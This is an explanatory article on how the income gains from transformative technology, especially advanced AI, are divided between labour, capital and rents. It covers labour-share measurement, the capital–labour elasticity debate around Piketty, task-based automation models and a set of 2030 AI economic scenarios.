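# How the gains from transformative technology are divided between labour, capital and natural resources

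## What is being divided: wages, returns, rents and profits

A transformative technology is one that changes output and work on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, the move to powered machinery that began in Britain in the eighteenth century. When such a technology makes an economy more productive, the extra income may go to workers as wages, to owners of machines and buildings as returns, to landowners as rents, and to firms with little competition as profits. Customers can also gain through lower prices. The economist Karabarbounis notes in *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (2023) that in 1817 David Ricardo called the division between labour and capital the principal problem of political economy.

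Most recent models are about advanced AI. Steam engines replaced muscle and computers replaced clerks' arithmetic, but both left a great deal of work that only people could do, and demand for that work helped wages rise with output. AI may leave much less of it. In the limit, software and robots could do every task that people can do, which economists call full automation. It is then not obvious why an employer would pay a person more than the machine costs. Firms can also build more computing capacity, but not more workers.

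### Five kinds of income

Whatever a customer spends on something new becomes either income for someone or tax. A country's national income is the total its residents earn from production in a year. The closely related gross domestic product (GDP) measures production inside the country's borders, before subtracting the wear on machines. Economists classify this income by why the recipient can charge for what they supply.

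Labour income is payment for work. It includes a nurse's salary and the hospital's contributions to the nurse's pension, as well as tips, bonuses and severance pay.

Reproducible capital is capital that people can make more of, such as machines, buildings and software. Its normal return is the least it must earn to be worth buying. Suppose a delivery van costs $40,000 and lasts eight years. It loses $5,000 of value a year, and the same money in a 5 per cent bond would have earned $2,000 in the first year. The van must therefore earn about $7,000 that year, after fuel and the driver's wage, to match the bond. If vans earn much more than that, other people buy vans, and the competition pushes earnings back down.

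In economics, rent is income from owning something whose supply cannot increase. The owner of a plot beside a busy railway station can charge more as the town grows richer, because competitors cannot create more land there.

Quasi-rent resembles rent but is temporary. When a quiet seaside town becomes fashionable, its three hotels can double their prices until other people build more. Owners of scarce AI chips can likewise charge high prices until chip factories catch up with demand.

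Pure profit is what remains after a firm covers its labour, materials and the normal return on its capital. It lasts only where something keeps competitors out. If a town's licensing rules allow only one pharmacy, the pharmacist can hold prices above cost year after year. A patent lets an inventor do the same until it expires.

Official statistics do not use these headings. In the Federal Reserve's *Distribution of National Income* (2026), employees' pay made up 62 per cent of US national income in 2024, or $15.0 trillion out of $24.2 trillion. Corporate profits made up 16 per cent, the income of unincorporated businesses 8 per cent, taxes on production (less subsidies) 8 per cent, and the rental income of persons 4 per cent. This rental income includes an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes. Interest and some small items made up the rest. The $3.8 trillion of corporate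 profit combines the return shareholders could have earned elsewhere, rent on land the companies own, and quasi-rent or pure profit.

Economists who want to separate normal returns from pure profit have to estimate the split, usually by assuming a normal rate of return and treating the rest of capital income as pure profit. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. If a country's capital is worth three years of its national income, raising that rate by one percentage point moves 3 per cent of national income from pure profit to normal returns.

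Lower prices can account for a large part of the gain, but they are not a sixth kind of income. Suppose new software lets an accountant complete twice as many tax returns in a day, and competition then halves the fee. The accountant's income in dollars is unchanged, but every client has money left over for something else. Economists count this gain when they measure incomes by what they can buy, so a real wage rises if pay goes up or prices come down. Adding the price cuts as a separate item would count the same gain twice.

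### Wages and labour's share are different questions

The labour share is the fraction of an economy's income that pays for work. By definition, then, the average real wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

growth of the real wage = growth of output per worker + growth of the labour share

Suppose output per worker doubles while the labour share falls from 60 to 40 per cent. In logs, output per worker has grown by 0.69 and the share has fallen by 0.41, so the wage has grown by 0.29, a rise of one third. In dollars, a worker who used to produce $100,000 a year and take home $60,000 now produces $200,000 and takes home $80,000. The part that goes to everyone else has tripled, from $40,000 to $120,000.

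Whether wages will fall and whether labour's share will fall are separate questions, though public argument about AI often confuses them. In this example, labour's share drops by a third and the worker is still better off than before. Once output per worker has doubled, the wage falls only if the share drops below 30 per cent. If output per worker rises tenfold, the share has to drop below 6 per cent. So in a very large boom, wages fall only if labour's share collapses almost entirely, as it does in some models of full automation. Wages can also fall while labour's share holds steady, if output per worker shrinks.

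The identity is arithmetic, not a causal explanation, and it is easy to misread in three ways, one of which concerns jobs. Output per worker can double because the same people produce twice as much, or because half of them lose their jobs while total output stays the same. If labour's share falls from 60 to 40 per cent, each person still employed earns a third more in either case. But in the second case total pay falls by a third, and half the original workforce has no wage.

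The sum is exact only if the same price index deflates both wages and output. Workers spend their pay on food and housing, whereas output also includes machine tools and software. If technology makes computers very cheap while housing stays expensive, output per worker can rise a lot without wages buying much more housing. When the two indexes differ, the identity needs a third term, the growth of output prices minus the growth of consumer prices.

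Third, the wage in the identity is an average over everyone with a job. Surgeons' fees and chief executives' bonuses count as labour income just as cleaners' wages do, so the average can rise while most workers' pay stays the same.

### Why one country has several labour shares

Modellers often use 60 per cent as a starting value for the US labour share. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the share for nonfarm businesses at 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026). Both numbers can describe the same economy, because the labour share depends on what statisticians count as pay and what they divide it by.

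The crudest measure divides employees' pay by total income before depreciation. *Shares of gross domestic income* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service, FRED, puts it at 50.9 per cent for 2025. This measure counts none of the income of the self-employed as pay for work. Karabarbounis gives the example of an Uber driver. The tax authority sees the driver's fares less expenses, but part of that sum is pay for driving and part is a return on the car, which the driver could have leased to someone else.

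There are two usual ways to split a self-employed driver's income between labour and capital. One assumes that labour's share is the same as in a company that employs drivers. The other assumes that the driver earns the same hourly wage as an employed driver. Karabarbounis prefers the first, partly because many people value being their own boss and would be better off than employees if they also earned the same hourly wage. The BLS uses the second. In 2024 its rule assigned labour $1.09 trillion of the $2.02 trillion of proprietors' income, or 54 per cent, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis table *Relation of nipa gdp to bls private sector current dollar output* (2026). In 2004 the figure was 70 per cent. The choice of rule therefore affects how fast the labour share appears to fall, as well as its level.

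Depreciation makes a bigger difference. In the first quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States*, employees' pay was 51 per cent of gross value added and 61 per cent of value added net of depreciation. The argument for the net figure is that nobody can live on output that replaces worn-out machines. Karabarbounis favours the gross figure for studying production because replacing machines uses real resources, and adds that depreciation is an estimate, so errors in it carry over to any net measure. The gap can also widen over time, because computers and software wear out or become obsolete faster than buildings. An economy that shifts towards them will show a falling gross share even if the net share stays the same.

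Housing pulls the labour share down because almost all the income it generates goes to the owner of the building. In Karabarbounis's industry data for 1987 to 2021, real estate produced 12.5 per cent of value added and paid only 7.8 per cent of that to labour. Leaving it out would raise the average labour share across all industries from 59 to about 67 per cent. Some economists leave it out because they consider the imputed rents unreliable and because many workers own their homes. Karabarbounis finds the second reason weak, since workers also receive dividends and interest. To him, this shows that the labour share may be a poor proxy for inequality, whichever industries it covers.

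Including government has the opposite effect on labour's share. National accountants value public services at cost, meaning pay plus depreciation, and assume that public assets such as schools and roads earn no net return. Labour's share of government output averaged 81 per cent over the same years under this convention, and 61 per cent in accounts that impute a return to public assets.

The line between pay and profit also depends on tax law. In an online appendix, Karabarbounis cites research by Smith, Yagan, Zidar and Zwick on S corporations, which pay no corporate income tax and pass their income straight to their owners. After a 1986 tax reform, more of these owners reported their income as profit instead of salary, which accounts for about one percentage point of the fall in the corporate labour share. Similarly, between a third and a half of stock options are missing from the official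 pay figures because employees pay capital gains tax on them.

The table works through several of these choices for a single year, 2024. The shares come from dividing the published totals.

| Measure, United States, 2024 | Labour share |
|---|---|
| Employees' pay ÷ GDP | 51% |
| The same, leaving proprietors' income and taxes on production out of GDP (one of Karabarbounis's two preferred measures) | 59% |
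| The same, also leaving out depreciation | 73% |
| Private business only, without proprietors' income or taxes on production | 60% |
| Private business, with BLS's estimate of proprietors' pay, and property taxes counted as income of capital | 58% |
| The same, with sales and excise taxes left in output | 55% |

Confining the measure to private business raises it only from 59 to 60 per cent, because excluding housing and excluding government have opposite effects. Taxes account for most of the gap between 60 and 55 per cent. Sales and excise taxes go to neither workers nor owners, so including them in the total makes both groups' shares look smaller. Some of the remaining two-point gap, from 55 to 52.8 per cent, is a real decline, since FRED's simple ratio fell by half a point between 2024 and 2025 alone. The rest is a mixture of further decline, differences in coverage and revisions to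 the data.

A model that starts from a labour share of 60 per cent therefore agrees reasonably well with the American accounts, so long as its "output" means income, before depreciation and excluding sales tax, that goes to workers or owners. The gap between that 60 per cent and the official 52.8 does not mean that workers have lost seven points of national income.

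## Whether capital replaces labour or needs it

Suppose labour initially receives 60 per cent of an economy's income and capital 40 per cent, as in many models. Machines then become so cheap that each worker has four times as many. Their owners have more to rent out, but each machine earns less because machines are less scarce. Capital's share rises only if the increase in the number of machines outweighs the fall in what each one earns, which depends on how easily firms can use machines in place of people.

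A taxi firm with ten drivers and ten cars gains almost nothing from an eleventh car. A car wash that installs more automatic brushes can employ fewer people to wash cars by hand. Economists measure this difference with the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, written σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labour when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of renting capital. If σ is below one, capital and labour are gross complements, and more of one raises the other's share of income. If σ is above one, they are gross substitutes, and more of one lowers the other's share.

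### Why the dividing line is one

The usual way to put σ into a model is the production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). It gives output Y from capital K and labour L:

Y = [a K^ρ + (1 − a) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on capital. In competitive markets a firm rents machines until the last one adds only as much as it costs, and hires workers on the same principle. The rental price r and the wage w then equal what one more unit of each input would add:

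r = a (Y/K)^(1/σ) and w = (1 − a) (Y/L)^(1/σ)

Multiplying r by K and w by L gives the two incomes. Dividing one by the other cancels Y:

rK / wL = [a / (1 − a)] × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

The exponent equals 1 − 1/σ. The 1 is the gain from having more capital, and the 1/σ is the loss from its lower price relative to wages. When σ is 0.5, 1 per cent more capital per worker cuts capital's relative price by 2 per cent. When σ is 2, it cuts the price by only half a per cent. When σ is 1, the two effects cancel and the shares stay constant. Economists call this case the Cobb–Douglas function and often assume it for convenience.

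In the example, capital's income starts at two thirds of labour's (40 against 60). If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so quadrupling capital per worker divides this ratio by four, to one sixth, and capital's share of total income falls to one seventh. If σ is 2, the exponent is one half, so the same increase doubles the ratio to four thirds, and capital's share rises to four sevenths.

| After capital per worker rises fourfold | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
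|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share (from 40%) | 14% | 40% | 57% |
| Output per worker | 1.43 times | 1.74 times | 1.96 times |
| Real wage | 2.04 times | 1.74 times | 1.40 times |
| Capital's income per worker | 0.51 times | 1.74 times | 2.80 times |

The wage rises in every column, but who gets most of the gain varies. When σ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of machines halves their owners' income.

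Making machines more productive has the same effect in the formula as adding more of them. If σ is below one, doubling each machine's productivity therefore lowers capital's share, while doubling each worker's productivity lowers labour's share. It is easy to mistake the direction of these effects, which causes much of the difficulty in estimating σ.

### Piketty's case for an elasticity above one

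The best-known argument that σ exceeds one comes from Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, which predicted that capital owners would take a growing share of income. *What's Wrong with Capital in the Twenty-First Century's Model?* (Raval, 2019) disputed the argument step by step.

Piketty starts from the premise that the ratio of capital to income settles at the saving rate divided by the growth rate. If a country saves 12 per cent of its income and growth slows from 3 per cent to 1, capital rises from four years' worth of income to twelve. The economists Krusell and Smith objected that people would probably save a smaller net fraction of their income as growth slowed, since more of their saving would go on replacing worn-out capital. Raval notes that the ratio would still rise, but by less.

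For capital's share of income to rise, the return on capital must also fall by proportionately less than the ratio of capital to income rises, which requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) above one. At a σ of 1.5, tripling the ratio raises capital's share by 44 per cent, for example from 25 to 36 per cent of income. At 0.5, the same tripling would cut the share from 25 per cent to about 8.

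Piketty put σ between 1.3 and 1.6 because capital's share and the capital–income ratio had moved together in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, both falling from 1910 to 1950 and both rising from 1980 to 2010. Raval ran the corresponding regression and got 1.34. But this inference assumes that the productivity of capital either stayed constant or moved independently of the capital–income ratio. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that the data cannot identify σ without some such assumption, because for any value of σ, some path of technology fits the same history.

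Piketty also measured capital by its market value. If investors come to fear that the state will nationalise a factory, its price drops even though it has the same machines and makes the same goods. When Raval removed capital gains from the ratio, the fall and rise disappeared in all four countries. Rognlie (2014), in *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital*, showed that changes in the price of capital tend to make the two series move together whatever σ is. He also traced almost all the long-run increase in the ratio to housing.

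Rognlie also objected that Piketty measured income after subtracting depreciation, while nearly all the studies that estimate σ use income before depreciation. Suppose capital earns 10 per cent a year before depreciation of 5 per cent. If accumulation lowers the gross return by a tenth, to 9 per cent, the net return falls by a fifth, from 5 to 4 per cent. Because diminishing returns reduce the net return proportionally more, the net elasticity is always below the gross one. With plausible American figures (a net return of 5 per cent, depreciation of 4 per cent, and gross output 1.19 times net output), the net elasticity is 5/9 × 1.19, or about 0.66, times the gross one. A net elasticity of 1.5 then requires a gross one of 2.27. Of 31 published sources that Rognlie tabulated from an earlier survey, only one put the gross elasticity at 2 or more.

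This seems to be the most damaging point against Piketty's mechanism, but it does not apply to every account of capital. In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014) argued that cheaper investment goods, especially computers, had led firms to replace labour with capital, and that this explained roughly half the fall in labour's share. They estimated a gross σ of 1.25, which Rognlie's factor would reduce to about 0.8.

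Karabarbounis and Neiman answered in a second paper, which the think tank Equitable Growth summarised in *Thomas Piketty, depreciation and the elasticity of substitution*. They showed that when technology makes capital cheaper, the gross and net elasticities lie on the same side of one, because a cheaper machine is also cheaper to replace and depreciation costs fall along with the gross return. In Piketty's account, people save more and the cost of replacing a machine does not change. Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, agrees that Piketty's account requires a net elasticity above one, whereas Karabarbounis and Neiman's requires only a gross elasticity above one. Falling prices for computing power fit Karabarbounis and Neiman's account, so for AI it is more relevant whether the gross elasticity exceeds one. Rognlie still thinks this is unlikely.

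### What the estimates can identify

Everyone in this dispute has the same difficulty estimating σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Firms may use more capital per worker because wages have risen or because new technology favours machines, and only the response to wages helps to measure σ.

Studies of one country over time have to assume how technology changed, and their estimates of σ can depend heavily on that assumption. Using data on American manufacturing from 1970 to 2010, Raval estimates σ at 1.9 if technical change favoured neither input, 0.56 if it could favour one input at a constant rate, and 0.69 if that rate could vary. The constant-rate estimate is also much less precise, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 1.07, because the regression attributes the long-run trend to technology and estimates σ only from short-run fluctuations. Firms take years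 to replace equipment, so those fluctuations may understate the long-run response.

Comparing countries avoids that problem. Karabarbounis and Neiman tested whether labour's share fell further where capital became cheaper faster. This removes trends common to the whole world and leaves variation that covers decades. But the method works only if capital's productivity improved at the same rate everywhere, or at rates unrelated to its price. Raval doubts this, in part because most countries import nearly all their capital goods. Machines may have become cheapest in countries that were opening to trade, and trade can lower labour's share in other ways. Glover and Short (2019) used Karabarbounis and Neiman's public data, estimated an elasticity near or below one, and concluded that capital accumulation could not explain the global decline. Bentolila and Saint-Paul (2003) found that, among countries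 at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares, which is also consistent with an elasticity below one.

Data on individual factories allow a cleaner test. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, compared American plants in places with persistently different wages. High local wages might reflect unusual local technology, so they also used differences in climate and local industry mix to isolate wage gaps with other causes. Plants facing higher wages used only modestly more capital per worker, with an elasticity of 0.3 to 0.5.

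A plant's elasticity is not the economy's, however. When wages rise, a bakery with automatic ovens can also undercut one that kneads by hand, and customers move between them. Oberfield and Raval add this in with a weighted average:

aggregate σ = (1 − χ) × plant σ + χ × elasticity of demand

The weight χ (chi) is zero if all plants use the same mix of capital and labour, and approaches one if some use only machines and others only people. With illustrative values of 0.4 for the plant elasticity, 4 for the demand elasticity and 0.05 for χ, the aggregate elasticity is 0.38 + 0.20 = 0.58. Their estimate for US manufacturing is 0.5 to 0.7, about a third of which comes from customers switching between plants. The method's main strength is that it needs no assumption about how technology changed over time, but it covers only manufacturing and takes the menu of available technologies as given. If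 the menu also responds to wages, they find that the elasticity lies between their estimate and one. Raval reports 1.1 for India from an earlier version of the method, with the same plant-level responses. The figure is higher because Indian factories differ far more in how much machinery they use.

Two statistical reviews pool published estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) puts the long-run value between 0.45 and 0.87, based on 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) covers 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, not confined to the United States. The raw average is 0.9, close to one, a convenient value for modelling. But the least precise studies report the largest elasticities,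 a sign that researchers tend to publish large, statistically significant results and drop the others. Correcting for this lowers the average to 0.5. Giving more weight to the methods Gechert and colleagues consider best lowers it further to 0.3, with an upper bound of 0.6.

Knoblach and colleagues attribute the differences between studies mainly to assumptions about technology, while Gechert and colleagues find that these assumptions have little systematic effect. Both reviews reject an elasticity of substitution of one. Neither can correct a flaw shared by the studies it covers, and Rognlie concedes that if some substitution takes a very long time, most of the literature may have missed it.

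Historical growth offers a rougher check on σ. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, point out that if capital had already been a good enough substitute for labour, accumulation alone could have sustained growth, and each new invention could have permanently raised the growth rate. Frontier economies have instead grown at a fairly steady pace for centuries, so it seems safe to conclude that σ has been below one, at least in rich countries.

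### Tasks that still need people

Capital and labour are complements even though machines replace people. Task models explain this by treating production as a set of tasks. A machine can take over a task from a person, as when combine harvesters replaced threshing by hand and automatic lifts replaced operators. But the tasks depend on one another, so a hospital with instant diagnoses and no nurses cannot treat many patients.

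A hypothetical care home has two equally important tasks, paperwork done by software and personal care done by people. If the elasticity of substitution between the tasks is 0.5, the CES function simplifies to Y = 2 / (1/M + 1/H), where Y is output, M is the amount of paperwork done and H is the amount of care. With one unit of each, output is 1 and half of it goes to each task.

If M rises a hundredfold while H stays at 1, output rises only to 1.98, and it can never pass 2 however much paperwork the software does. The price of a unit of paperwork falls to one ten-thousandth of the price of a unit of care, so although there is a hundred times as much paperwork as care, total spending on it is only a hundredth as large. Care's share of income rises from 50 to 99 per cent, and the carers' wage nearly quadruples. If the elasticity between the tasks were 2, output would rise thirtyfold and the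 carers' share would fall to 9 per cent, but their wage would still rise to 5.5 times its starting level.

Economists call this drift of spending towards the slow-improving task the Baumol effect. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, describe such tasks as weak links, because output can never exceed what the scarcest task allows. They calculate that if AI did all the tasks now done by software with infinite productivity, and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by about 2 per cent, assuming an elasticity between tasks of 0.5. The gain is small because software is only about 2 per cent of GDP. If AI did the same for cognitive work worth a third of GDP, output would rise by a little under a fifth, at their preferred elasticity of 0.3.

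The share of income going to computers in American private business rose from about 3.7 per cent to 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though computing power has grown enormously. Computers took on more tasks over those years, which on its own should have raised their share, so the fall is decent evidence that tasks are complements.

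Better machines may lower capital's share of income, but that share has not collapsed. One explanation is that machines also spread to new tasks, as in the 2019 model by Aghion, Jones and Jones on which Jones and Tonetti build. Automating a task moves income from labour to capital and concentrates workers on the remaining tasks. Benjamin Jones and Liu showed that this can roughly offset the effect of better machines, leaving the shares stable. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken over no new tasks, capital's share of private business income would have fallen to about zero by 2023. The actual share was 42 per cent.

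That figure is uncertain because they assumed the elasticity of 0.3 and asked ChatGPT to judge, task by task and decade by decade, what machines already did. If automation had gone half as fast as estimated, their lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people would drop from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. These numbers don't change the direction of the two forces, but they do affect which is stronger. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), tasks are complements, yet capital's share still approaches 100 per cent because automation spreads faster than the Baumol effect can shift income back to labour.

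### Why past estimates may not hold

The σ that economists estimate between capital and labour therefore depends on how many tasks machines can do. Jones and Tonetti show formally that the elasticity between capital and labour equals the elasticity between tasks when the set of automated tasks is fixed, and is higher when firms can automate more tasks as wages rise. Every estimate above comes from a period when many essential tasks could not be done by machines at any realistic price.

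The care home has 100 units of software and one unit of human carers. If a robot can now provide care exactly as well as a person, the owner splits the machines so that each task gets 50.5 units, counting the human one. Output rises from 1.98 to 50.5. The tasks are as complementary as before, but the person is now one of 101 interchangeable units and earns 1/101 of the income. Labour's share falls from 99 per cent to 1 per cent, and the wage drops by about three quarters, to exactly where it stood before the software improved. An economist who measured σ in this home at any earlier date would have correctly got 0.5, but that figure would not have predicted the fall in labour's share or the wage.

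Trammell and Patel's argument depends on this change. They think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a future in which labour is no longer a bottleneck, and they expect extreme inequality to follow. A critic can accept every estimate in the literature and still agree with them about that future. They and their critics still have to settle whether some essential tasks will always need people.

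Historical data give little help in predicting whether machines will eventually do every task. Jones and Tonetti fit their model to American private business since 1950, then vary only what happens to the last tasks. If machines eventually do everything, capital's share of income goes to 100 per cent. If people permanently keep 3 per cent of tasks, capital's share goes to zero. If the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, capital's share stays near 37 per cent. Growth is almost identical in all three cases for the next 75 years. Jones and Tonetti list work that is likely to stay with people for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Wiring looks like an engineering problem that robots could solve. For the kindergarten and the patient, much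 also depends on whether families would accept a machine that did the job equally well.

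## Automation task by task

Most task models leave aside the preferences of families and patients and assume that a firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. If a clerk earns $30 an hour and processes ten forms an hour, each form costs $3. A machine that rents for $50 an hour and processes twenty forms an hour costs $2.50 a form, so the firm installs it. In a country where clerks earn $20 an hour, a form costs only $2 by hand, so the firm would not install the same machine.

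If w is the wage, r the rental price of a machine, and q the hourly output of each, a machine takes over the task when

r / q(machine) < w / q(worker)

The tasks in an economy can be ranked by how far machines outperform people at them. If each task goes to whichever can do it at lower cost, machines do all the tasks above some point in the ranking and people do all those below it. That point moves down when machines improve, when they become cheaper to rent or when wages rise.

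Champernowne described an economy of this kind in 1961, and Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, based a theory of growth on it. Zeira concluded that firms adopt labour-saving machines only in countries with high productivity, which widens the gap between rich and poor countries. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, add that each new machine also raises the wages of the workers it does not replace, because they have more equipment to work with. Higher wages then make the next machine worth buying.

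In Zeira's 1998 model, automation drives labour's share of income to zero in the long run, but actual labour shares have stayed far above that. Nakamura and Zeira avoid this result by letting new tasks for people keep appearing. Automation in their model depends on those new tasks, because if the work left to people dwindles, workers crowd into what remains, each adds less to output, wages fall, and firms stop buying machines. They conclude that unemployment caused by automation shrinks towards zero over time. However, they assume that labour's share never falls to zero, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. They also assume that tasks are gross substitutes, while the shrinking share of income that goes to computers suggests they are gross complements.

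### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, separate three ways in which technology changes the demand for labour. In displacement, people lose tasks to machines, along with the pay for doing them. The productivity effect raises demand for labour because automated tasks cost less, so the economy produces more and needs more people for the tasks that machines cannot do. Reinstatement is the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage, as when office computers created work for people who maintain networks. In this framework, automation always lowers the share of work that people do, and new tasks always raise labour's share of income.

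The productivity effect is larger when the machine saves more money. Suppose a supermarket chain pays its cashiers $10 million a year and replaces them with self-service tills that cost $9.5 million a year. The cashiers lose $10 million in pay, and the chain has only $500,000 to pass on in lower prices or spend on other staff. If the tills cost $2 million, the cashiers lose the same amount, but $8 million is left to create demand elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the first case "so-so" automation, because the machine is just good enough to take over the task and saves little. For a given number of automated tasks, workers as a whole do better when the machine saves more.

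*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) expresses the same balance as an equation, in which the wage change equals the productivity effect minus the displacement effect. The wage is output per worker times labour's share of output, and the productivity effect raises the first while the displacement effect lowers the second. In the paper's baseline, 10 per cent more AI capital lowers labour's share by about 1 per cent, but the wage rises because output per worker rises by more. If AI were a perfect substitute for labour, the displacement effect would be larger than the productivity effect and the wage would fall.

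The amount of new work created is harder to measure. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that in the United States new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, but appeared at only about half the rate of automation from 1987 to 2017. They attribute the slower growth of employment in the later period to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, slower creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth. They infer task gains and losses from industry-level data instead of counting tasks, so they could mistake other causes of a falling labour share, such as rising profits, for displacement.

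In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which models the effects of advanced AI, labour's share of income settles at about 40 per cent if no new tasks appear and at about 60 per cent if new tasks fully offset automation. Output is nearly the same in both cases, because the simulation assumes that new tasks are as productive as the automated ones. It ends slightly lower when labour's share is higher, because workers save less of their income than owners of capital do.

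### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete recent application of the task model to AI. The Anthropic Institute published it in September. The Institute is part of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and has a commercial interest in how people see AI's effects. Korinek and colleagues say their scenarios are not predictions, and they attach no probabilities to them.

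The model divides American workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office work, employ 62 per cent of workers, and AI affects only their tasks. Everyone else, from electricians to care assistants, does work that AI does not touch. Labour starts with 60 per cent of income, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so tasks are gross complements. Five inputs then describe what AI does:

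| Input, with its value in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| m: share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| d: share of the work on those tasks actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| a: log gain in productivity where AI does or assists the work | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| ψ: share of AI use that replaces the worker instead of assisting | 50% | 75% | 90% |
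| ρ: new human tasks for each automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

A log gain of 0.30 makes the work 35 per cent more productive, and one of 0.80 more than doubles its productivity. The share of the economy's work done with AI, which is the product of m and d, is 4, 12 and 30 per cent in the three scenarios. All three start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI affected 14 per cent of tasks and did about a tenth of the work on them. The 14 per cent comes from records of how people use Claude, mostly from late 2025, and the Institute calls it conservative. The 2030 values are assumptions.

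To a first approximation, labour's share then changes as follows, where s_K and s_L are the starting shares of capital and labour and r is the rental price of capital:

change in ln(labour share) ≈ −(1 − ρ)ψmd + (1 − σ)ψmda − (1 − σ)(s_K/s_L) × change in ln r

The term −(1 − ρ)ψmd measures displacement, which is the work that AI takes over completely less the new tasks that people gain. It does not contain the gain a, because labour loses all the pay for an automated task however little the machine saves.

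The next term, (1 − σ)ψmda, restores some of that income to labour through the Baumol effect, as when cheap software raised the carers' share in the care home. A larger saving restores more, so labour's share falls most when the machines are only so-so.

The last term covers the scarcity of capital. AI raises the demand for machines, which raises their rental price. Users cannot easily do without the tasks that machines perform, so they spend more on them, and capital's share rises further.

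In the substantial scenario the three terms are −0.068, +0.020 and −0.015. They sum to about −0.062, which lowers labour's share from 60 to 56.4 per cent, close to the exact result of 56.1. The approximation is less accurate in the extreme scenario, where it gives 48 per cent and the exact result is 45.2.

Replacing the elasticity of 0.5 with the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer changes the labour share in the substantial scenario by only about a tenth of a percentage point, because the formula's second and third terms largely cancel. Raising ρ from 0 to 1 increases the share from about 55 to 61 per cent. At these magnitudes, the labour share depends much more on how much work AI takes over, and on whether new work replaces it, than on the elasticity.

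These are the results for the start of 2030. Wages and GDP are compared with a path on which AI never arrives:

| Outcome in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
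| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The average wage rises in all three scenarios, though by much less than output. In the extreme scenario, the average wage overstates workers' gains because it covers only people with jobs. Higher unemployment cancels nearly all of the wage gain, leaving total pay only 0.5 per cent above its path without AI. Capital income is 81 per cent higher, so almost all the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

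In this model, displacement lowers the average wage only by making capital scarcer and more expensive. If firms could add machines at an unchanged rental price, the wage would rise by the whole productivity gain, however many tasks labour had lost. So-so automation is risky because it requires a lot of new capital but raises productivity only a little. Korinek and colleagues model one such case, which keeps the substantial scenario's reach, adoption and gain per task but assumes 90 per cent automation, no new tasks, slow re-employment and capital that is hard to add. GDP ends 7.2 per cent higher, while total pay falls by an amount equal to 4.3 per cent of GDP.

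The gap between the two groups of workers has a different cause. AI does not do the electrician's work, and demand for that work rises as the economy grows richer. In the model's long run, cognitive workers move into such jobs, which leaves a single wage. By 2030 few have done so, because it takes time for a software engineer to retrain as an electrician.

How far cognitive wages fall depends on how quickly employers cut pay when they need fewer people. The model assumes, with little evidence, that pay makes half of the remaining adjustment each year. If pay adjusted immediately, cognitive wages in the extreme scenario would be 42 per cent lower and only 2.6 per cent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If it adjusted very slowly, their wages would be 2.8 per cent higher but 24 per cent of them would be unemployed. The −11.5 per cent in the table is one point in this wide range, and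 cognitive workers lose heavily at both ends, through lower pay or through unemployment.

The model has no advances in robotics, so the 33.6 per cent wage gain outside cognitive work depends on machines not learning to do that work too. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely for this reason. The model also assumes that everyone within a group earns the same wage, and that a displaced worker who finds a job in the other group earns its full wage at once. People who change occupation tend to take a pay cut, so the model probably understates the losses of those who move. It has no explicit saving decisions, and capital grows by a fixed percentage for each 1 per cent rise in its rental price.

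The model probably overstates the fall in labour's share because it ignores further improvement in machines that already did their tasks before 2024. Such improvement would strengthen the Baumol effect.

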